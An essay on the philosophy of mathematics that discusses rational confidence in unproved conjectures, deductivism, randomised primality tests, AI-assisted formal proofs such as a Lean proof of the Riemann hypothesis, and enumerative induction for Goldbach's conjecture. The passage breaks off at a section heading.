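# Rational confidence in unproved mathematics and how AI systems should hold mathematical beliefs

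## What it means to believe mathematics that has not been proved

Mathematicians firmly believe many statements that nobody has proved. For example, they widely expect π to be a normal number, which means that in the long run each of the ten digits appears equally often in its decimal expansion, as does each of the hundred pairs of digits, each of the thousand triples, and so on. The Alignment Research Center's essay *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses this example, which was unproved when the essay was published. Counting digits can't settle the question, because normality concerns the whole infinite expansion, and any finite run of digits, however lopsided, is compatible with the digits evening out later.

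A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted. Proving it means deriving it by valid steps from axioms, the statements a theory starts from. Refuting it means proving that it is false, which for a general claim takes only one counterexample. Goldbach's conjecture, from a letter that Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler in 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, so one even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would refute it. A statement stops being a conjecture once someone proves or refutes it. The claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour was a conjecture until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with the help of a computer in 1976.

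Most published proofs mix prose and symbols and leave small steps to the reader. A formal proof spells out every step so that a computer program can check it. *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the received view that mathematical method consists of proof, whether informal or formal. Everyone accepts that mathematicians also guess, experiment and follow hunches on the way to a proof. The dispute is about whether anything short of a proof can justify believing the result.

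If we can believe a mathematical statement without a proof, the belief will usually come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) explains it in terms of fair bets. Someone with credence 0.2 in a statement regards 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Suppose you know only that the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π is odd. It seems natural to spread your belief evenly over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which gives each a credence of 0.2. The digit is not random, and the 0.2 reflects the limited knowledge of someone who has not computed it.

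It is harder to assign probabilities to general claims. Kurt Gödel considered the statement that, for every *n*, at least one digit between the *n*-th and the *n*²-th digit of π is not zero, and he thought its probability approached 1 as one verified it for larger and larger *n*. George Boolos, commenting on this passage, was unsure whether it made sense to ask how probable the statement is once it has been verified up to *n* = 1,000,000, or at which *n* its probability would pass .999. Betting does not answer these questions, because a bet on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation would never be settled. MacFie remarks that most mathematicians do not quantify their confidence.

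### Lakatos and Putnam on "quasi-empirical" mathematics

Philosophers call mathematics quasi-empirical when mathematicians test its claims by their consequences, as scientists do, as well as by proof. The term's two best-known advocates disagreed about what such tests can achieve.

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in London under the influence of Karl Popper, came to the idea through the failure of Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive all of mathematics from self-evident axioms of logic. Russell turned out to need some axioms that were either not self-evident or not logic, such as one positing infinitely many objects. He then argued that we believe some axioms chiefly because of what follows from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos found similar remarks in Carnap, Quine, Gödel and von Neumann. He concluded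 that mathematics has the structure Popper had ascribed to science, with conjectural axioms in place of theories and their mathematical consequences in place of observations.

Lakatos distinguishes Euclidean from quasi-empirical theories by where truth values enter and how they move. In a Euclidean theory, truth enters at the axioms and flows down to the theorems. In a quasi-empirical theory, truth values enter at particular statements, and when one of those is false, its falsity flows back up and discredits the axioms. This is puzzling if taken literally, because valid inference carries truth down and falsity up in every deductive system. Shi (2022), in *The Quasi-Empirical Epistemology of Mathematics*, resolves the puzzle by asking whether we have independent grounds for the axioms or for the particular statements. Shaffer (2015), in *Lakatos' Quasi-empiricism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*,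 found from Lakatos's archive that he first wrote "empiricist" and had switched to "quasi-empirical" by 1965. The new term could include theories whose tests are not observations of anything in space and time.

In Lakatos's account, counterexamples test mathematical claims. His best-known case is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube with a smaller cube removed from its middle has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Mathematicians can respond by narrowing the definition of a polyhedron or by finding the hidden assumption in the proof, and Lakatos argued that mathematics grows through this process. He thought a whole axiom system could be falsified by a contradiction or by a clash with the informal mathematics that the axioms were meant to capture.

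Shi rejects both. The principle that every property determines a set leads to Russell's paradox, yet some logicians keep the principle and adopt a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Shi also holds that nothing justifies rejecting an axiom because it conflicts with an informal statement. The first objection seems weaker insofar as these logicians save the principle only by changing the logic, since the principle combined with the original logic is still refuted. The second is harder to answer, because Lakatos never fully explained why informal statements should count against axioms.

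Lakatos held that a false consequence refutes the axioms of a quasi-empirical theory, but true consequences, however many, don't show that the axioms are true or probable, or justify believing them. Such a theory is at best "well-corroborated, but always conjectural". But he later urged Popper to allow a "whiff" of inductive support in science, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same allowance might then apply to mathematics.

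Hilary Putnam (1975), in *What Is Mathematical Truth?*, asked why mathematicians should not supplement deduction with hypotheses that mathematical "experiments" have confirmed, a move Lakatos had forbidden. One of his examples is Euler's discovery that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Euler's derivation was not rigorous, but Putnam judged that agreement to 30 decimal places put the result beyond dispute. Another example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If being prime is roughly independent for neighbouring odd numbers, there are infinitely many such pairs, and many mathematicians find that reasoning plausible. Putnam extended the point to axioms, siding with Ernst Zermelo, who had defended the axiom of choice partly by listing theorems that seemed unprovable without it. Bueno (2013), in *Putnam and the Indispensability of Mathematics*, finds two claims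 here, that an axiom's consequences can support it and that plausible reasoning counts even when it falls short of proof.

Putnam also argued that mathematicians cannot do without quasi-empirical methods. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list will prove every truth about the whole numbers. Putnam concluded that anyone who refuses quasi-empirical methods can never find any of the truths left over. That does not follow. Gödel showed that each such system misses some truths, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he did not show that any truth is unprovable in every system. A stronger system may prove what a weaker one misses. Part of Putnam's argument still holds, because mathematicians need a reason to accept the stronger system's new axiom, and if the axiom is not self-evident, its consequences are an obvious place to look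 for one.

### Why a coherent reasoner cannot doubt a theorem

If Putnam is right, an unproved mathematical claim gains some support when it passes a test. Probability theory is the natural tool for working out how much, but it fails almost immediately.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the statement *D*, that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A finite computation settles the digit, so the axioms of arithmetic imply *D* if it is true and its negation if it is false. The laws of probability require that if *A* implies *B*, then Pr(*A*) ≤ Pr(*B*). Someone who is certain of the axioms and whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey these laws, must therefore give *D* probability 1 if it is true, the same as 1 + 1 = 2, and probability 0 if it is false. But the sensible credence for a person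 who has not computed the digit is about 0.1, which violates these laws.

The theory behind this result idealises reasoners as logically omniscient, meaning that they already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. It leaves out logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Someone unsure about *D* has all the data and lacks only the time or computing power to use it, unlike someone unsure about tomorrow's rain, who lacks data.

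Conjectures raise the same problem as digits. If Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms, a coherent reasoner already gives it probability 1, and checking another million even numbers cannot change that. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture. They could not use ordinary probability theory to work out by how much, because it already assigns the conjecture probability 1 or 0 if a proof or refutation exists.

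The usual defence of the probability laws, that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, doesn't help either. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts as fair and that together guarantee a loss. Suppose *D* is true and you sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if *D* is true. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the ticket, and you lose 90 cents in every logically possible world. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that you lack. To be safe from every Dutch book of this kind, you would have to be logically omniscient.

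I. J. Good was among the first to see the problem, and he proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. Ian Hacking proposed a different weakening and also called for looser Dutch book conditions. One natural way to weaken coherence is to let Pr(*A*) exceed Pr(*B*) until the reasoner has proved that *A* implies *B*. Daniel Garber started from Clark Glymour's question of how a fact that everyone already knows can support a new scientific theory, as the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's. Garber named this the problem of old evidence. To solve it, he proposed a reasoner who can learn that a theory implies a fact, which a logically omniscient reasoner never has to learn. Eells later found flaws in Garber's arguments and in Hacking's solution. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the law also leaves the main question unanswered, because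 it permits a credence of 0.1 in *D* without explaining why 0.1 is better than 0.6.

MacFie explains why looking at *D* alone cannot give an answer. If we ignore the effort of thinking, the best credence for any single statement is its truth value. We can instead grade a method that someone applies to many questions within a limit on computing. A person who gives 0.1 to "this digit is a 7" for each of ten thousand uncomputed digits of π can expect about a thousand of the statements to turn out true. This match between stated credences and how often the statements turn out true is called calibration. The digit statements form an obvious batch, but two careful people may disagree about which other statements belong in a batch with a famous conjecture.

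### Programs as mathematical objects

A program with fixed code turns each input into an output by definite rules, so what it does on every input is a mathematical fact. An exact statement of what a program must do is called its specification. For example, a specification might require a routine, given any list of numbers, to return the same numbers in increasing order. The claim that the routine meets this specification is a conjecture like any other until someone proves or refutes it. The same is true of programs that use random numbers, if the random numbers are treated as part of the input. Some questions about software are outside mathematics, such as whether the hardware works, whether the machine is running the code its owner thinks it is, and which inputs will arrive.

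The translation also works in the other direction. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that turns one string of bits into another, and the Alignment Research Center shows how to write Goldbach's conjecture as a claim about circuits. Let *C* be a circuit that reads five whole numbers *k*, *p*, *q*, *a* and *b*, all greater than 1, and outputs 1 exactly when *p* + *q* = 2*k*, *ab* ≠ *p* and *ab* ≠ *q*. A number is prime when no such *a* and *b* multiply to give it. The conjecture then becomes:

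For every *k* there exist *p* and *q* such that, for all *a* and *b*, *C*(*k*, *p*, *q*, *a*, *b*) = 1.

For *k* = 5, *p* = 3 and *q* = 7 work, since they add up to 10 and no *a* and *b* multiply to 3 or to 7. But *p* = 4 and *q* = 6 fail because *a* = *b* = 2 gives a product of 4. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so the full conjecture concerns a family of circuits, one for each size of *k*. The question for each circuit is finite, but with 64 bits for each of the five numbers there are 2<sup>320</sup> possible inputs, roughly 2 × 10<sup>96</sup>, which is too many for any machine ever to check one by one.

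A trained neural network is a program of this kind, with numbers learned in training instead of rules written by a programmer. It does far better on its training data than a network with random numbers would. That is a surprising mathematical fact about the learned numbers, and the Alignment Research Center wants to find the structure that explains it, partly to estimate the risk of rare failures. An AI system that reads its own code, or another system's, is like the person who has not computed the digit of π. The code determines what the program will do on any given input, but the system may be unable to work it out. Trial runs cover only some of the inputs, and a proof may be too hard to find. Many of the system's beliefs about code will therefore be beliefs in unproved mathematics, and it needs a way to decide how strongly to hold them.

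### The rival accounts

Deductivists hold that only a proof justifies belief in a mathematical statement. Defenders of enumerative induction hold that a general claim gains support when every instance checked so far is true. Bayesians in the tradition of George Pólya raise their credence in a conjecture when its consequences turn out true, when someone proves an analogous statement, or when a serious attempt at refutation fails. The mathematician Timothy Gowers relies on the principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason, and he is confident in a conjecture when he sees no sign of a reason for it to fail. A fifth account rests on heuristic arguments, which estimate an answer by assuming that unexamined quantities are unrelated. The estimate changes when someone finds a relation. Logical induction treats credences as market prices and requires that no efficiently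 computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

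## The view that only proof justifies belief

The deductivists' demand for proof is old, and René Descartes applied a similar standard to knowledge in general. In the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work of the 1620s, he advised readers to reject merely probable opinions and accept only what they could grasp clearly at once or deduce from it by equally clear steps. Gottlob Frege, who published the first modern system of formal logic in 1879, wanted proofs without gaps because a gap can hide an assumption. He thought a proof both puts a statement beyond doubt and shows which other truths the statement depends on.

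Mathematicians today won't call a result a theorem until someone has proved it, and for good reason. An expert can check a proof line by line and identify the line where it fails, so the reader need not trust the prover, who could be a stranger or a machine. Mathematicians can also build on proved results, because valid steps from true premises never lead to a falsehood, however long the chain. If they instead accepted statements at 99% confidence and built a theory on 100 of them, the chance that all 100 were true would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, assuming the errors were independent.

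A deductivist can still agree that Goldbach's conjecture is a good bet, but denies that good odds, however good, justify belief.

### Evidence from random tests

Randomised tests for prime numbers challenge this view because they give overwhelming mathematical evidence that a number is prime without proving it. Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed the best-known one in the 1970s. To test an odd number *n*, we write *n* − 1 as 2<sup>*s*</sup>*d* with *d* odd, and pick a random *a* between 1 and *n* − 1. We divide *a*<sup>*d*</sup> by *n* and take the remainder, then keep squaring the latest remainder and dividing by *n* again until we have *s* remainders. The number passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or if any of them is *n* − 1.

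A prime always passes, for two reasons. If *n* is prime, *a*<sup>*n* − 1</sup> leaves remainder 1, so one more squaring would bring the sequence to 1. And the only remainders whose squares leave 1 on division by a prime are 1 and *n* − 1, so the sequence has to start at 1 or pass through *n* − 1. Take *n* = 561, where 560 = 2<sup>4</sup> × 35. With *a* = 2 the four remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1. The square of 67 leaves remainder 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is not prime. (It is 3 × 11 × 17.)

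Rabin proved that a composite number (a product of smaller numbers) passes for at most a quarter of the possible values of *a*. The chance that it passes 20 independent rounds is therefore at most (1/4)<sup>20</sup>, about 9 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. The chance that a number that has passed is composite also depends on how common primes are. About one in 115 odd 100-digit numbers is prime, so if you pick an odd 100-digit number at random and it passes 20 rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about one in ten billion. A reasonably fast method for settling primality with certainty has existed since 2002, but the philosophical question is what to believe when you have only the random test.

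The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no principled reason to reject probabilistic proofs. He looked for a goal of inquiry that accepted proofs serve and probabilistic ones don't. Certainty doesn't qualify, because mathematicians accept long proofs whose chance of containing a mistake is far higher than 10<sup>−12</sup>. Understanding doesn't qualify either, because they accept proofs that work through case after case and explain very little.

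Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that Fallis had overlooked a social goal. An acceptable proof is transferable, meaning that a relevant expert will become convinced just by considering its steps. Suppose a paper lists 20 values of *a* and the remainders for each. A reader can check every calculation, but the list is good evidence only if the author chose the values at random. For some composite numbers, a dishonest author could search for 20 values that pass and publish only those. So the reader has to trust the author, which proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

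This seems to explain well what mathematicians publish, but it does little to support deductivism. Someone who has honestly run the test still has excellent reason to believe the result, even if a written report doesn't convey that reason well to others. The reason is also more transferable than Easwaran suggests, because a sceptical reader can rerun the test with fresh random numbers. Jeffrey Jackson argued in a reply that same year that randomised arguments are transferable on any suitable definition.

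### Trusting the axioms

Frege's own work exposed a different problem. He wrote gap-free proofs from a short list of axioms, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that the axioms led to a contradiction. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so Frege's system could prove anything. Checking his proofs more carefully would not have helped, because the steps were valid.

Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, argues that non-deductive evidence is the natural way, and perhaps the only way, to justify the consistency of mathematics as a whole. The main obstacle to proving it is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. No consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, can prove its own consistency. A stronger system may be able to prove it, but anyone who doubts the weaker system has at least as much reason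 to doubt the stronger one. Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would reassure nobody, since an inconsistent system can also prove itself consistent.

The evidence for the standard axioms of set theory is about a century of heavy use without a contradiction, together with an intuitive picture of sets that makes the axioms plausible. A deductivist who gives this evidence no weight has no reason to believe any theorem that depends on those axioms. The deductivist could reply that mathematicians only know conditionals of the form "if the axioms hold, so does the theorem". This reply is consistent, but it gives up the claim to know the theorems themselves, and if the axioms were inconsistent, the conditional would be true for every theorem and also for its negation.

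Paseau also points out that most people's mathematical beliefs, including most mathematicians', come from testimony. He believes Fermat's Last Theorem because reliable sources told him that Andrew Wiles proved it, and his evidence that they are reliable is partly empirical. Deductivists can accept this as long as the chain of testimony ends with someone who has the proof. Paseau then considers the more radical suggestion that non-deductive evidence is sometimes enough for knowledge without any proof at the end of the chain.

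### Arguments that look like proofs

Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a few months later it turned out to have a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired after a year of intense work. The usual view is that only a proof can justify belief. De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, thinks this view is too strict, because it implies that Wiles had no justification in 1993, although he had been as careful as anyone could ask.

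De Toffoli focuses not on proofs but on "simil-proofs", her term for arguments that look like proofs to the relevant experts. Some are not proofs, and the experts can't always tell which. A simil-proof is more likely to be genuine if it is simple and has had a lot of the right kind of scrutiny. She requires the argument to be shareable, meaning that trained people could grasp its content and supposed correctness from a written or spoken presentation. Sharing matters because it lets other mathematicians find mistakes. No single person has to grasp the whole argument. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is so long that checking it takes many people, each working on a part.

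For De Toffoli, this kind of justification always requires an argument, and being a reliable source of true answers is not enough. She sets aside the choice of axioms and the kind of conjecture-testing Putnam recommended. But her account removes one of the deductivists' main reasons for treating proof as special, its supposed infallibility. A deductivist could answer that in 1993 Wiles had a good excuse for his belief but no justification. This may be mostly a disagreement about the word "justification". Either way, someone with a long, unrefereed argument should have a credence noticeably below 1 in its conclusion.

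How far below is hard to say, because nobody knows how many published proofs are wrong. Some errors have lasted for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Daniel Gorenstein declared the classification of the finite simple groups complete in 1983, but one large case was unfinished, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it only in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages. Both of these theorems were true, but a 1991 theorem in topology by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky turned out to be false. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that it was false, but he did not locate the mistake in the proof, and Voevodsky was not convinced until 2013.

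### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Formal proof is the natural remedy for human error because a computer checks every step. In November 2026 mathematicians got an extreme example of such a proof. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … to complex numbers *s*. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. His conjecture is equivalent to a strong limit on how far the number of primes up to *x* can differ from a standard estimate. Most number theorists already believed the conjecture on other evidence.

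On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It also covered the generalised hypothesis for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. He published it only as code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, with no paper to explain it. The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

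The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four within a day. Alpöge had used the formal statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts in number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement. The kernel and several other checkers, some written by third parties in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They ran on an exported copy that could not execute anything, in case the source files hid malicious code. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof. Those guarantees are relative to set theory, so even here confidence depends on axioms whose consistency nobody has proved from anything safer.

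Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind the theorems and found no errors.

The proof still lacked an explanation. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short note on the ideas read as if an insane person had written it, and added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization" (*Transformation*). *After the heroes* (McBurnett,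 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

People have started to close the gap. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The shorter edition passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Rubinstein has also drafted an unfinished 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright.

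De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have a special status because they give reasons that don't depend on testimony, and that a proof must be intelligible and shareable to do this. In principle, a reader can check an ordinary proof for themselves.

The part about testimony seems weaker than the part about understanding. Anyone with enough computing power can download the files and run a checker without trusting Alpöge or Claude. This proof therefore does better than Wiles's did in 1993 on the deductivists' own point about not having to trust the prover. The day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that within about eight hours several people had reported problems they found in the draft with the help of AI models.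 Someone who cared only about whether the hypothesis was true had much better reason to trust Alpöge's unreadable proof than Masullo's.

But the believer's reason is now partly empirical, because it rests on the outcomes of computer runs, one's own or other people's, and on a belief that the hardware and checkers work. Nobody became convinced by considering all 17 million lines, which Easwaran's definition requires. This is a problem for using transferability to exclude randomised tests. If rerunning a program is an acceptable substitute for reading the steps, a reader who reruns a primality test with fresh random numbers is in a similar position, apart from a known error probability of less than 10<sup>−12</sup>. Fallis's case therefore looks stronger after November 2026 than before.

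Mathematicians know *that* the hypothesis is true without knowing *why*, much as Frege's two jobs for a proof would lead one to expect. The Lean files put the statement beyond reasonable doubt and record every dependence between its lemmas, but in a form that nobody has understood. Mathematicians lack a usable account of the main idea, including which steps are essential, whether the method would work elsewhere, and how to shorten it. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. Their claim that it is not sufficient is hard to accept without qualification, since this proof plainly justified many people in being more confident, but it is easier to accept as a claim about understanding. The mathematician Terence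 Tao has urged colleagues to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing it.

The proof may also come to meet De Toffoli's own criterion as it shrinks. Probably no community could have grasped 17 million lines, but 76,000 lines, divided among readers, might be comparable to other enormous proofs that mathematicians already accept. Many of them want to try to understand it. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

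### Proving the wrong statement

The first of Buzzard's questions was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because the formal statement already existed, but it can be much harder in other cases. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes its specification, the exact statement in the code, but not that this is the statement people had in mind. For example, a checker would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true because there are no such primes.

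A dispute in August 2026 concerned this gap. A group is a set with an operation like addition or the composition of symmetries, and every group gives rise to an algebra of operators called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups can produce the same algebra, but Alain Connes conjectured around 1980 that this never happens when a group satisfies two conditions. The first, ICC, requires every conjugacy class except the identity's to be infinite. A conjugacy class is a set of elements that the group's own symmetries carry into one another. The second condition, Kazhdan's property (T), is a kind of rigidity. On 1 August OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture, and released 37,000 lines of Lean that constructed different groups with the same algebra.

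The next day J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas posted a paper arguing that the counterexample failed. 梦晨 (2026) describes the objection in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Nielsen matched the objects in the code to their mathematical originals and concluded that one of the groups was not ICC and did not have property (T). If so, either the code's version of property (T) differed from Kazhdan's, the proof covered only part of the group, or the group in the code was not the one in OpenAI's accompanying description. Nielsen thought the lemmas about ICC dealt with a transformed object and missed certain central elements of the original group. A central element commutes with every element, so it forms a conjugacy class by itself, and any central element other than the identity would violate ICC. Nielsen conceded that whether the lemmas covered the final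 group depended on how two parts of the construction fitted together, and had not independently checked whether the other group was ICC.

Nielsen then formalised the objections in Lean, and that code compiled too. If Lean's logic is consistent, both formal results were true, so they could not have been contradictory statements about the same objects. At least one of them did not mean what its author thought, and running the checker again could not show which.

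The disagreement was still circulating on 13 September, when the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted Nielsen's abstract, which ends with the claim that the conjecture "remains open". By then there was strong evidence that it was no longer open. Zhou (2026) constructs a different pair of groups in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* and gives an ordinary written proof that they refute the conjecture. Zhou had help from another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had assembled a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement.

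In outline, Zhou's two groups combine the same commutative group *D* with the same group *H*, but *H* acts on *D* differently in each. An action here means that each element of *H* rearranges *D* in a way that respects addition. A Fourier transform turns *D* into a space of points with a notion of volume, and the von Neumann algebra depends only on that space and on how *H* moves its points, not on how the points add. Zhou finds a relabelling of the points that preserves volume and turns one action of *H* into the other, so the two algebras are the same. But the relabelling uses a quadratic formula and does not respect addition, so it gives no match between the groups. Zhou proves separately that no match exists, and that both groups are ICC and have property (T).

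That settles the conjecture, regardless of whether OpenAI's code was correct. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T), contrary to Nielsen, and explains that the two groups in the basic pair differ because only one contains elements of order four. The reference site MathWorld also treats OpenAI's groups as a counterexample. There seems to be no point-by-point published reply to Nielsen and no retraction, so the dispute ended mainly because other mathematicians accepted the disproof once they had a second construction and a readable explanation of both.

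Nielsen's worry was still reasonable in general. The QbitAI article cites an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems. The audit produced 4,833 findings, including false statements, vacuous theorems and unsound axioms, all of which had passed machine checking.

The formal proof may also fail to correspond to the written proof that comes with it, even when both aim at the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this happened with OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a bad step with a different, valid one. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can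 solve. A reader therefore can't treat Lean's acceptance of the formal proof as a check of the written one, though neither point casts doubt on a theorem whose formal statement is right.

The paper may also claim more than the formal theorem. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof for one. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that OpenAI makes broader claims in its six papers, including that there are infinitely many of these spaces. A reader who is certain of the single counterexample should believe the broader claims only as firmly as the written arguments justify.

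Mathematicians judge whether a specification captures what they meant by reading it closely and checking that familiar objects satisfy its definitions and that the expected theorems follow. They have no formal procedure for this. They would reject a formal definition of "prime" that made 9 prime, for example. Lakatos and Putnam described this kind of testing by consequences, and a deductivist who relies on formal proofs needs it before any formal proof can count as evidence.

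## Whether checking more cases supports a general claim

Nobody has a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, formal or informal. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still treated it as unproved on 4 December 2026. But Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed it by computer for every even number up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. For each even number *n*, their program looked for the smallest prime *p* such that *n* − *p* is also prime. According to Oliveira e Silva's web page *Goldbach conjecture verification*, this took about 782 years of processor time, and *p* was never larger than 9,781. A volunteer computing project called Gridbach is trying to extend the record.

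Someone who concludes from these cases that the conjecture holds for every even number is using enumerative induction. The next even number could still be an exception. Philosophers disagree about whether the checked cases should raise confidence in the conjecture at all.

### Baker's argument from small numbers

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that they should not. Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, a paper from 2024, breaks his earlier argument into five steps:

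1. Every case we can check is "minute", meaning that we could write the number in ordinary decimal notation, using exponents but not towers of exponents.
2. Infinitely many numbers are not minute, and we can never check any of them.
3. The size of a number makes a difference to its properties.
4. So any sample we check is biased.
5. So the sample gives no support to a claim about all numbers.

The third step comes from Frege, who wrote that position in the number series matters in a way that position in space does not. For example, no number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, but some of the hundred numbers after ten billion do, and primes are much rarer there. Baker objected that the numbers vary with size and we can only ever sample one end of them. He did not think that variety alone defeats induction, since a scientist can take a varied sample of a varied population,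 or that infinity alone does, since scientific laws may also cover infinitely many cases.

Baker claimed on this basis that enumerative induction *ought not* to make mathematicians more confident in a claim about infinitely many numbers, and also that in general it *does not*.

The history of Goldbach's conjecture fits the second claim fairly well. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1922 that there was "no reasonable doubt" about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's partial list of past checks, the conjecture had been checked up to 10,000 in 1885 and did not reach 100,000 until 1938. So two leading number theorists were nearly certain when the checks covered less than a ten-trillionth of the range they cover now. A table that Georg Cantor published in 1894 had impressed mathematicians more. It gave the number of ways to write each even number up to 1,000 as a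 sum of two primes, and this count tended to rise with the size of the even number.

But mathematicians do give checked cases some weight. In 1919 George Pólya noticed a pattern in how many prime factors numbers have, checked it up to 1,500, and published it as a conjecture that he and others then tried to prove. The philosopher James Franklin has argued that some conjectures are more worth investigating than others partly because the evidence for them is stronger. Baker now accepts this. If a mathematician has checked one conjecture up to 1,000 and an otherwise equally attractive one for only a handful of numbers, it makes sense for her to work on the first.

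Franklin also defends the general principle. He sees no reason to think that evidence supports a mathematical conjecture differently from a scientific one. He thinks mathematics is the better place to study induction, because the uniformity of the laws of nature can't explain its success there. This is a good reply to someone who accepts induction elsewhere but rejects it in mathematics just because mathematical truths are necessary. It is less effective against Baker, who objected to a particular kind of sample. Someone can accept induction in general and still distrust an unrepresentative sample, such as a poll that reached only one age group.

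### When size bias matters

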